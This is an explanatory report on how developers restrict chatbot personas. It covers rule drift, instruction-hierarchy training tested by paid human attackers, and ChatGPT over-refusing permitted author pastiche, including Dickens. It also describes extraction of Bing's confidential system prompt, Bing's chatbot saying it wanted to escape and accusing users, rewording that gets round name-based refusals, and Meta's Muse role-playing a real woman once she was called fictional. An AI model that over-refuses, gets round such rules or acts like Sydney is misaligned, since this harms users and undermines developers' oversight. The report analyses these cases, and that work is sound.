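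Repeating the instruction helps a chatbot follow it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a 2024 experiment with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised obedience by 22.3 points on average. A developer can automate this, but it adds text to every message. Canaverde and colleagues also found that replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

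Drift may also help safety. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites evidence that models eventually return to their default way of answering. That would undo an instruction against a trained habit such as the goblins, but it might also pull a chatbot out of a character that a user had requested. However, the character's earlier lines stay in the conversation as examples for the model to continue, and none of these experiments shows which influence is stronger.

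### Many rules at once

Each patch is short, but developers rarely delete old ones, so a system prompt can grow into a long list. Mu and colleagues counted the testable rules in prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 per prompt, with many more in some. They then added between 1 and 20 conditional rules to a text-adventure game's prompt and triggered them with harmless messages. For all five models tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, the pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20.

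Newer models can follow longer lists of rules, but they still have a limit. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 simple rules, such as words to include or avoid, and used a program to check every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all of their rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
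| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 would have written a faultless essay under 40 rules in about 77% of cases (0.938⁴) if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten and its mistakes were independent. The actual figure was 23.8%. The added rules were also mostly simpler than the five that every essay had to follow, so the model seems to have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. Eliav's preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed, but the broad pattern matches earlier work.

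Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message didn't prevent the collapse. At 160 rules, the move helped two models, hurt two, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

A developer with one important ban mainly needs to know whether a model will follow it alongside other rules. Tests that score each rule separately give higher figures than tests that require a response to follow every rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) tested 20 models on including up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best model included 68% of the words when given 500. That figure is out of date. Arize claims a tenfold improvement in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, which describes a 2026 repeat of the test. Arize sells tools to AI developers. Including a word is also easier than staying out of a role that a user keeps asking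 for.

The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often each rule applies. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of word substitutions to make in a meaningless text, and found it could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to about 18. A ban on a rarely requested persona may therefore interfere less with the model's ability to follow other rules than a rule about tone, which applies to every sentence.

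Kutomanov's survey describes a 2026 study in which Mittal gave models a second task alongside their formatting rules. Compliance dropped most for instructions about the end of the answer and barely dropped for prohibitions. If the same is true of long system prompts, models may stop following the developer's rules on tone and format well before they break a ban on a style or persona. But Mittal's prohibitions concerned the form of an answer, and no user was trying to get past them.

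### Rules that name examples

Developers usually write a patch after something has happened, so they naturally list what they saw. OpenAI listed the six creatures it had found, including goblins and pigeons, then added a general phrase to cover others. Without that phrase, the instruction would not have clearly applied to badgers, for example.

The same choice arises with personas. A developer can name the characters that have caused trouble, which is precise but misses a newly invented character with the same traits. The developer can instead describe the whole type, such as characters who take pride in crime, but the chatbot might then refuse to help a novelist write a poisoner. The style experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest that a list could miss a lot, since the styles that weakened refusals had little in common and differed between models.

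Researchers have measured how well models generalize from the examples in a rule less often than they have measured related problems. Mu and colleagues added a list of banned words to about half of their handwritten test cases, and their models passed those cases much less often. This shows that models have trouble even with the examples a rule names, but the test did not measure how well they generalize from those examples to others.

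In a 2025 experiment that Kutomanov describes, Dong and colleagues gave models several close variants of the same task, with the instruction reworded or extra material added. They credited a model only if it succeeded on every variant. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than under the usual measure, and 18.3% lower for GPT-5, the most consistent model. Some of that drop follows from the stricter scoring, since even random errors would make success on every variant less likely. The result still suggests that a developer who tests a patch with one phrasing will overestimate how well it works.

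A developer could measure how many variants a rule misses by writing it from half of the known problem cases and testing it on the other half, along with harmless requests that resemble them. Testing the rule both as a list and as a general description would show how many more problem cases the description catches and how many more legitimate requests it refuses.

Measured compliance also depends on how answers are checked. Kutomanov cites work by Harada and colleagues in which 65.7% of answers satisfied all ten of their instructions when another model graded them, but 21.3% did when a program checked them. No simple program can detect whether an answer is in character, so a human or a model has to check compliance with most bans on a voice, and developers may easily overestimate how well a patch works.

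### Training models to rank instructions

Many of these failures reflect how developers trained the models, so training can reduce them. OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own system message comes first, then the message from the developer of the product, then the user, and finally text from tools, such as a web page that the model has opened. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. Start with all possible answers, *B*₀, and go through the sources from the top. If *C*ᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy source *i*, then

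*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any answers remain, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if none do.

The model should follow each instruction unless it conflicts with one from a higher-priority source. If the developer requires English and the user wants fewer than 50 words, a short English answer satisfies both. If the developer forbids a persona and the user asks for it, no answer can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the request for the persona.

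To teach this, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5-Mini simple exercises in which a higher-ranked message set a rule, such as never to output a given word. They kept the rules easy so that a failure would show that the model had ranked the messages wrongly, not that it lacked the ability to follow the rule. During training, a second model wrote, tested and revised messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and a program scored the answers. Some exercises contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure. The model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations was 0.773 when training included these exercises and 0.613 when it didn't.

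| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average obedience to the higher source, 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

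The training also made written safety rules more effective. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% before training to 0.7% after, and the trained model was about as helpful with the policy as without it. This is the strongest evidence for prompt-level restrictions, because it suggests that a developer can train a model once to respect the system prompt and then add or change rules as needed.

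Human attackers still succeeded against the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, although only 0.4% of their individual attempts worked. They were 127 paid workers who could revise their messages as often as they liked, made an average of 52 attempts per task, and competed for bounties of usually $510. When the researchers also had the model check its own answers, and counted an attack as failed if the model found a violation, the attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks. The tasks were of the same types as those in training, so attackers might do better against an unfamiliar kind of rule. When the researchers trained another model to attack this one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising as it learned.

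The last two rows of the table show losses for ordinary users. Guo and colleagues call the losses slight, but people who never tried to break a rule also got answers that scored lower on style. The training also did not make the model better at ranking the system message above the developer message. If OpenAI restricts a persona for every product and a company's own prompt asks for that persona, OpenAI's rule is no more likely to prevail than it was before the training.

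Other developers can train smaller models to follow the ranking better. After Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on realistic system prompts with examples of good and bad answers, it followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all of their benchmarks. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, argue that existing training sets, including OpenAI's, cover rules that restrict an answer but omit an important kind of conflict, in which the two sources contain different tasks. For example, the system prompt may tell the model to translate a text that itself contains a question.

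The researchers built 9,544 examples of this kind and added them to part of an existing set from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They scored each model by dividing its performance on tasks with a conflict by its performance on the same tasks without one. Compared with training on the NVIDIA examples alone, adding the new examples raised this score by 18.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 points for Gemma4-12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts fell by less than one point. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models. In a few cases a model did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers regard as a sign of excessive caution.

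Ranking instructions by source doesn't determine which rule a model should follow when rules from the same source compete. The exercises in *IH-Challenge* combined at most six rules, far fewer than the lists that every model failed to follow in Eliav's test. The ranking also doesn't ensure that the instructions themselves are good. In xAI's account of the Grok posts, the bot followed instructions that the company itself had put in place. A model better trained to apply the ranking might have followed them more faithfully.

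## Refusing to imitate named authors and people

A ban on imitating named authors looks easier to enforce than a ban on villain personas, because a user who wants an author's voice usually names the author. ChatGPT began to refuse such requests in 2026, and several journalists tested it while its behaviour was changing.

### ChatGPT's refusals in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Gary (2026) describes the method in *Pourquoi ChatGPT refuse d’imiter Stephen King, Houellebecq ou Agatha Christie*. No Latency sent each chatbot the same seven requests and collected 35 responses. Two requests asked for a pastiche of a living author and two for a pastiche of a dead one. One asked for a gothic scene and another for a noir passage, without naming an author. The last asked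 for an analysis of a living author's prose and told the chatbot not to imitate it. The testers opened a new session for each request and recorded the first response, without rewording the request or arguing with a refusal.

ChatGPT refused both requests to imitate living authors but fulfilled both for dead ones, one of whom had died recently. Perplexity refused all four requests, and Gemini fulfilled them all without a visible warning. Claude wrote the texts but added reservations about their originality. Copilot generally replaced the author's name with broader traits, such as rhythm and atmosphere, and wrote from those. All five chatbots wrote the gothic and noir scenes and analysed the living author's prose.

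By 27 July, Ars Technica had found ChatGPT refusing to write as Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway, as well as living authors such as Stephen King, J.K. Rowling and Amy Tan. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) concludes that OpenAI had extended the restriction within two weeks. This is probably right, but the two tests don't prove it, because No Latency didn't name the authors it tested and Ars Technica may have tried different ones. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, identifies the audit's dead authors as Dickens and Hemingway, but Gary described one of them as recently dead, which hardly fits Hemingway, who died in 1961, let alone Dickens.

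No Latency also kept only one response per request, so its results can't show whether ChatGPT applied a rule consistently or erratically. If ChatGPT had a 50% chance of refusing each request for a named author, regardless of the author, it would still have produced the audit's exact pattern one time in 16.

Later tests gave less consistent results. On 28 July, Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reported that the chatbot had declined to imitate Agatha Christie. The same day, it refused Keverenge's request to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style but agreed to use Shakespeare's and Christopher Marlowe's. Two days later, it refused Gary's request for a text exactly in the style of the French novelist Michel Houellebecq. By late August, according to SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers*, ChatGPT refused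 to imitate the Malaysian novelist Ahadiat Akashah but still imitated three other living Malaysian writers.

OpenAI didn't announce a new rule or publish a list of authors. Gary points out that nobody had established whether the behaviour extended to every model, language and country, or to the API. There seem to be no published tests after August, so ChatGPT may have changed again. Infobae's summary of the August and October revisions to the Model Spec doesn't mention a rule on imitating authors. The August changes it lists are clarifications about teenagers and a section on what OpenAI's models can and can't do.

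### What users got instead

ChatGPT usually followed its refusal with a substitute. It offered Ars Technica an original piece about "small-town dread" in place of one in King's voice. Hajdari, in *Copyright win*, describes a Fast Company test in which ChatGPT declined to imitate John Steinbeck and then, unprompted, wrote a 750-word story set in the Depression. An accompanying note described the story as drawing on broader qualities such as stark naturalism and vivid rural landscapes. In place of a Houellebecq imitation, ChatGPT wrote a detached satire about a lonely 47-year-old man who orders sushi on Sunday evenings.

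Engadget thought ChatGPT's response to a request to imitate Christie was more of a disclaimer than a refusal, since it went on to write a mystery with the qualities she is known for. The substitutes may still be worse, as Hajdari reports that they often read flatter than the originals, with short paragraphs and little flow. But this impression comes from a few samples, and it would be fairer to compare the substitutes with the imitations ChatGPT wrote before the change.

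Offering substitutes fits OpenAI's preference for safe completion over flat refusal. How well this protects an author depends on how much of the author's style the model leaves out.

### Does copyright explain the refusals?

Most reporters inferred that OpenAI was trying to reduce its legal risk. Authors and publishers have repeatedly sued the company over its use of books in training, and one complaint cites the model's "uncanny ability" to generate text similar to copyrighted work. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI extended the restriction from living authors to any author whose work is still under copyright. Its main evidence is ChatGPT's reply to Engadget that Christie's works were still under copyright.

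That reply is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a refusal without any information about the rule or training that caused it. The reason was also only partly correct. Christie died in 1976 and her works remain in copyright in Britain until the end of 2046, but her novels of the 1920s are already in the public domain in the United States.

Dickens is a clearer test because he died in 1870 and his works are out of copyright everywhere. Under a rule based on copyright, ChatGPT should have imitated him, as it did Shakespeare and Marlowe. Conversely, ChatGPT imitated the three Malaysian writers, although SAYS reports that they are alive and hold their copyrights.

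OpenAI may still have intended a copyright rule that ChatGPT applied badly. A model that learned to refuse from examples of famous novelists might wrongly refuse to imitate Dickens and fail to refuse for writers it had seen less often. Or OpenAI may have meant to cover every named author, and ChatGPT imitated Shakespeare and Marlowe by mistake. When Gary asked ChatGPT about its limits, its reply was that it might now refuse to imitate even Proust or Victor Hugo if the user wanted an extremely faithful copy. By that account, the closeness of the imitation matters more than copyright, but this is again only ChatGPT's description of itself. OpenAI has given no public reason and did not respond to Ars Technica's request for comment.

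A copyright rule would also go further than the law requires. In the United States, copyright protects an author's expression but not their style, although an imitation can infringe if it becomes "substantially similar" to the original. OpenAI stays well inside this limit by refusing the exact style and offering the general mood. The refusals may also strengthen its position in court, since Hajdari notes that they let OpenAI argue that ChatGPT inspires writers and does not reproduce their work. They could serve that purpose even if ChatGPT still fulfilled many requests for imitation.

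Neither these reports nor the pattern of refusals suggests that OpenAI meant to stop jailbreaks. ChatGPT kept writing horror stories and murder mysteries, so someone could still try to hide a prohibited request in one.

### Why a name is a weak trigger

An author's name is shorthand for features of style that the model learned in pretraining, and a user who describes those features without the name can get much the same text. Hajdari thought this might still work after the change. ChatGPT's reply to Gary supported that view, since it included an example of how he could describe Houellebecq's style in a request it would accept.

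Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had already made this criticism in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They note that users can get around a refusal tied to an author's name by rewording the request, and that training a model to avoid imitation may not cover every kind of imitation.

A developer could check the finished text instead of the request, but it is hard to say what the check should look for. If a program scored stories for their resemblance to King's work, some of his own books would score lower than stories by writers he has influenced, so any cut-off strict enough to protect him would also block some of those writers. A check for copied wording would not help much either. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models to imitate individual authors, readers found the results convincing even though they scored only 0.16 to 0.23 for overlap with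 the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 has a narrower rule and declines to imitate the style of a living artist, according to The Next Web, which found no equivalent rule for text in the December 2025 Model Spec. It is usually easy to check whether an artist is alive, whereas copyright terms vary by country and by work. ChatGPT's behaviour in the July audit matched the DALL·E 3 rule, and its later refusals went beyond it. But the rule still depends on recognizing whose style the user wants, and a user can describe a painter's colours and brushwork without naming the painter, as easily as they can describe a novelist's sentences.

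### Playing a real person

A near copy of a real person can do nearly as much harm as an exact one, though a near copy of a novelist's style may be an acceptable compromise. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, reported that an adult performer who works as Vanniall tested Muse, Meta's chatbot. Some of her fans had told her that they practised talking to her with chatbots. She posed as one of them to see whether Muse would stop a fan who ignored her boundaries.

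Muse agreed to play Vanniall at a friendly convention meeting. She then asked for a version of herself who wouldn't say no to anything, and Muse refused. It also refused to research her work and decide from that what she would consent to, saying that her professional work doesn't show what she would agree to in private. But Muse agreed to create a "fictional" woman who was otherwise indistinguishable from her. That role-play, set at a convention, became sexually explicit, and Cole reports that Muse encouraged and escalated the fan's advances. A real fan had recently grabbed Vanniall at a convention and tried to pull her away with him.

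Meta allows Muse to have sexual conversations with adults, so the refusals were more about the performer being a real person than about the sexual content. Muse's stated reason for refusing applied equally to the copy, since a fan could use either to rehearse the same encounter with the same woman. Cole describes only one performer and a few helpers, so the test can't show how often Muse accepts such copies, but it does show how little a refusal can achieve when the model treats a character as fictional because someone has called her fictional.

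ChatGPT's replacement for King leaves out some of what makes a story recognizably his, and any writer is free to use small-town horror. Muse's replacement left out only the claim that the woman was real. Both chatbots offered the nearest permitted alternative, which gave authors some protection but Vanniall almost none.

### Grammarly's author personas

The writing tool Grammarly had a feature called Expert Review, which offered feedback "inspired by" well-known authors and academics chosen by the company, including Stephen King and the scientist Carl Sagan. BusinessGhana reports that Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, withdrew the feature in March 2026 after protests from people whose names it had used.

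Superhuman had at first planned to keep the feature and let those people opt out. Wes Fenlon, a gaming journalist among them, called an opt-out by email "laughably inadequate". The journalist Julia Angwin brought a class action alleging that the company used the identities of hundreds of writers to sell subscriptions. Her lawyer said more than 40 people had contacted him within a day of the filing. Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive, apologized for misrepresenting the experts' voices but said the legal claims had no merit. He said the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin sued and was working on a better way to include experts.

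Superhuman could withdraw the feature without having a model judge what counted as imitation, because the company had put the names into the product itself. Users probably lost little, since Mehrotra said few people had used the feature, though he had an interest in playing down its reach. OpenAI can't remove imitation from ChatGPT this way because its users supply the names.

Angwin objected to the quality of the advice as well as the use of her name, saying the edits attributed to her made sentences worse and more complex. Since readers might believe the advice was hers, a poor imitation could damage her reputation more than a good one. A novelist worried about lost sales has more to fear from a good imitation, because a poor one is unlikely to replace her books.

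### How good the imitations are

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this in a preregistered study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of their style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain.

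The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They divided the books into short excerpts, had a model describe the content of each one, and trained the copies to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the original passages that the human writers had to emulate out of the training.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They chose the one they thought was better written or, when shown the author's original, the one they thought was closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

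Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If *p* is the probability that a reader chooses the AI excerpt, the odds ratio is

(*p* / (1 − *p*))².

Squaring the odds makes the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 74% of the time. In the table, the percentage after each odds ratio is its value of *p*.

| Method and question | Trained writers | General readers |
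|---|---|---|
| Prompting: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompting: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuning: closer to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuning: better written | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

With prompting alone, the trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the AI's writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts on both questions. The two methods used different sets of authors and models, but that doesn't fully explain the improvement. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned imitation for style more often than the prompted one.

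Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés and other habits that make AI text recognizable. Pangram, a leading detector, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The AI's text would still need a lot of editing to become a novel.

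The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance, so their results reflect a wide range of tastes. The human imitators were talented students, so the study doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI to the imitated authors themselves. It also tested excerpts of about a page. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, writes that nobody has yet shown that current systems can write good book-length fiction while reliably keeping to a specified style.

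The prompts in the study were also far more detailed than a typical user's. A one-line request gives the model much less information, especially for a less famous writer. In *Thousands of AI‑written books*, the historian Beers (2026) describes asking Claude for an essay in her own style and struggling to recognize herself in it. Its imitation of George Orwell was better, although she doubted that anyone would mistake it for his prose. The models in the study date from 2024, though, and newer ones may imitate better from a prompt alone.

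ChatGPT's refusals apply to prompting, the weaker method. The fine-tuned imitations came from a model that the researchers trained through OpenAI's API, and nobody has shown that the refusals extend to such models. The refusals are more likely to stop someone who wants a birthday poem in a novelist's voice than a business that wants to sell books in that voice, because the business has a good reason to spend $81 on fine-tuning.

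### The authors' case

Authors object first to the lack of consent. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview about the study, calls this the central ethical issue, because authors may have no real control over whether developers use their books to build systems that can imitate them. Their second objection concerns compensation, since a model can produce imitations on a scale that no human could match. The Authors Guild, an American professional body, updated its guidance in May 2026 and advises writers not to use AI to copy another writer's distinctive voice, particularly for profit or in a way that reduces the value of that writer's work.

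Human writers have always imitated one another, which is legal. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this but argue that an AI system is different because its developer must first copy the books. The US Copyright Office has warned that AI-generated books could dilute the market for the works that developers copied. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, the judge ruled for Meta but accepted market dilution as a legal theory.

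On this basis, Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a compromise in which courts might let developers train general models on copyrighted books if the developers also prevented the models from imitating individual authors, except in parody. Refusing to imitate authors would then be a condition of using the books. Any gaps in those refusals would matter more than they do now, because authors would have given up a claim in return for that protection. As an alternative, they suggest that courts could require clear labelling of AI-written text, although their study can't show whether labels would change what readers prefer.

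The judge in *Kadrey* thought dilution would do little harm to established authors such as Christie and more to newcomers, whose books might go unnoticed among AI-written ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues think established authors are at risk too, because readers liked the imitations of distinctive voices. If the judge is right, ChatGPT's refusals protect the authors who need protection least. A new romance writer competes with romance novels in general, and ChatGPT can write those without anyone's name in the request.

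### The case against the restriction

The refusals took a working feature away from writers who used it. The Next Web quotes a Reddit user whose detailed prompts had produced exactly the text she wanted until ChatGPT stopped accepting authors' names. Others complained that it had started rejecting their custom prompts. Pastiche is an old literary exercise, and much of it does not reduce anyone's sales.

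Some research also depends on imitating named authors. Scholars at Washington University in St. Louis asked GPT for original works in the style of ten 19th-century authors, including Jane Austen, Mark Twain and Charles Dickens, the university reports. A chatbot that refused to imitate Dickens could not be used for that part of the work. Wilkens proposes going further by using AI to simulate how literature develops under different cultural conditions, which would require models that follow whatever style a researcher specifies.

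A chatbot that refuses requests to imitate a named author could also refuse the author the rule protects, because it can't easily verify who is asking. Beers was experimenting when she asked for an essay in her own style, but another writer might want a first draft in her own voice.

Nobody has counted how many of the refused requests were harmless. It is also unclear whether refusing them counts as a false refusal, because OpenAI hasn't published the rule ChatGPT is supposed to apply. The Model Spec generally lets users choose a style, so by that standard the refusal to imitate Dickens looks like a mistake.

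The effect of a refusal on authors and users also depends on what other chatbots allow. In July, a writer whom ChatGPT refused could take the same request to Gemini and get the imitation without a warning, so she lost a few minutes and the imitated author gained little protection. A rule shared by all the main developers would protect authors better but leave scholars and writers of pastiche with fewer alternatives.

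## Removing personas and long conversations from the product

Superhuman withdrew Grammarly's author personas altogether. Other developers have removed custom characters, long conversations and, in OpenAI's case, a single menu item, the Nerdy personality. A removal applies to everyone, or to everyone in a group such as under-18s, whereas a refusal depends on what the user asks for.

Removing personas and long conversations from the product is much easier to enforce than instructing the model to avoid them. Ordinary software can hide a menu or count messages, and a user can't change the count by arguing with the chatbot. But removing a persona also ends every harmless conversation with it.

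Removing a persona from the product doesn't change the model, so users may still be able to ask for a similar character in an ordinary conversation. If the developer removes it for only one age group, it has to work out how old each user is and can get this wrong, an error that removing the persona for everyone avoids.

### Bing Chat's written rules

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4. Within two days a user named Kevin Liu had got the chatbot to reveal the rules in its system prompt, and the programmer Willison (2023) published extracts. Microsoft later confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. BGR's *Bing's secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) notes that such rules weren't unusual, since OpenAI had similar ones for ChatGPT.

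The rules called the chatbot Sydney, an internal name it was not allowed to disclose, and required it to introduce itself as Bing. It also had to decline to write jokes or poems for influential politicians and treat the rules as "confidential and permanent". According to the list in the AI Incident Database, its answers had to be positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging, but not vague, controversial or off-topic.

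The chatbot soon broke several of these rules in public. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, it gave its name as Sydney and professed its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that it also told him he was "not happily married" and said it wanted to escape the search engine. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) collected other examples. The chatbot demanded an apology from one user and accused another of lying. When a third asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, it insisted that it was still 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus.

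Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February post about the preview's first week, that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were positive. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give responses that didn't fit its intended tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's messages.

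The second cause meant users could give Bing a persona without asking for one. A hostile or romantic message drew a reply in the same tone, which then influenced the replies that followed. Microsoft thought most users wouldn't run into this, because it took a lot of prompting.

Microsoft also wrote that it had to develop the product with the public because "this can't be done solely in the lab". The company may have had earlier warning than this implies. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* describes similar complaints from a public test in India, dating from November 2022.

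### Five turns a session

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing chat users to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier messages. The model then processed its written rules with only a short conversation, and had no earlier strange replies of its own to continue.

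Microsoft gave its reasons more fully that April in *The new Bing* (2023), a document on its approach to responsible AI. It called the problem "conversational drift" and listed the limit on turns separately from its classifiers and its system prompt, which it called a metaprompt. Microsoft had kept all three in use, so the limit supplemented its written rules rather than replacing them.

It also stopped Bing from discussing itself. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that Bing now politely refused to continue even when asked "How are you?" Popular Science expected the cap to hinder jailbreaks too, because some build up over several messages. The cap would do little against jailbreaks that fit into one message, such as the role-play templates that Chowdhury and colleagues tested.

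Microsoft announced the cap in its 17 February post *The new Bing & Edge*, saying that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Some reports misreported the second figure as 1% of users, though a few people may have held most of the long conversations. Neither figure shows how many users the cap affected. If Microsoft counted questions and replies as separate messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the 1% leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which were also over the new limit.

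Users complained at once. Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, quotes a Reddit user who wrote that Microsoft had "lobotomized her" after the bad press, and an editor at New Scientist who found the restricted chatbot useless. Some users also had complaints unrelated to Sydney's personality. A developer said the limits made it hard to work through a complex coding problem, and another user said the answers had become too short to be useful even when he asked for detail. Bing also still made factual errors, such as agreeing with Tangermann when he repeated a false claim about the James Webb telescope.

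Microsoft began to relax the cap the following Tuesday, raising it to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. It said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, and on 8 March the limits became 10 turns a session and 120 a day, as Digital Trends (2023) reported. By 13 March, less than four weeks after introducing the cap, Microsoft allowed 150 turns a day and 15 a session, the session length at which it had first reported trouble, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing gets a personality makeover you may not like* (2023).

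In the meantime, Microsoft gave users a choice of tones. In its release notes, the company described "Precise" as shorter and more focused on search, "Creative" as longer and more descriptive, and "Balanced" as in between. The menu restored some of the variety users had lost, but Microsoft now chose the options. Users had previously been able to draw the chatbot into almost any tone, often without meaning to.

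The executive who announced the March increase credited the engineers' steady progress. That may be right, but the cap's own effect is hard to judge because Microsoft introduced it on the same day as the ban on self-discussion and was changing the product daily. Microsoft had a way to measure that effect. Its April document describes a system that simulated conversations, used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones and recalculated the results whenever Microsoft changed a safeguard, but the document gives no results for the cap.

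Even without those figures, a limit of 5 turns must have prevented failures that only appeared after 15. It would not have prevented every failure, since the argument about *Avatar* began with an ordinary question and a chatbot can insult someone in its first reply.

### Character.AI and open-ended chat

Microsoft's cap was temporary and applied to all users. Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters and talk to them, made a lasting cut to what it offered young users only, after narrower measures had failed to end concern about them.

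In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with the company's characters, and the lawsuit described those conversations as grooming and sexual abuse. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to block sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also tried parental controls and stricter filters.

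These measures depended on recognizing harmful characters and messages among the millions that users produced. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, shows that this could fail badly. Soon after the lawsuit, she and her colleagues found many characters devoted to suicide. Some were described as offering help with suicide prevention but romanticized suicide in conversation, and one discouraged a tester from contacting a real helpline.

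On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would cap these chats at two hours a day and then lower the cap, Fortune (2025) reported. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. To identify users under 18, the company combined its own model with outside services such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

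Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* (2026) gives the clearest account of what teenagers lost. Before the ban, its researchers spent more than eight months in Character.AI's official community on the chat platform Discord and analysed 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17. Of these users, 59% had created their own characters. Some used familiar fictional characters for comfort, such as a pep talk before a maths test. Others wrote long stories with them, and one teenager had produced a three-book saga.

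The researchers argue that the ban ended this creative use along with the harm it was aimed at. It did end the live conversations, though teenagers can still make some kinds of story on the site. People who join a fan community are probably more enthusiastic and creative than the average user, and teenagers in trouble may not post about it there. The study is good evidence that the ban took away something teenagers valued, but it can't show how many of them were affected.

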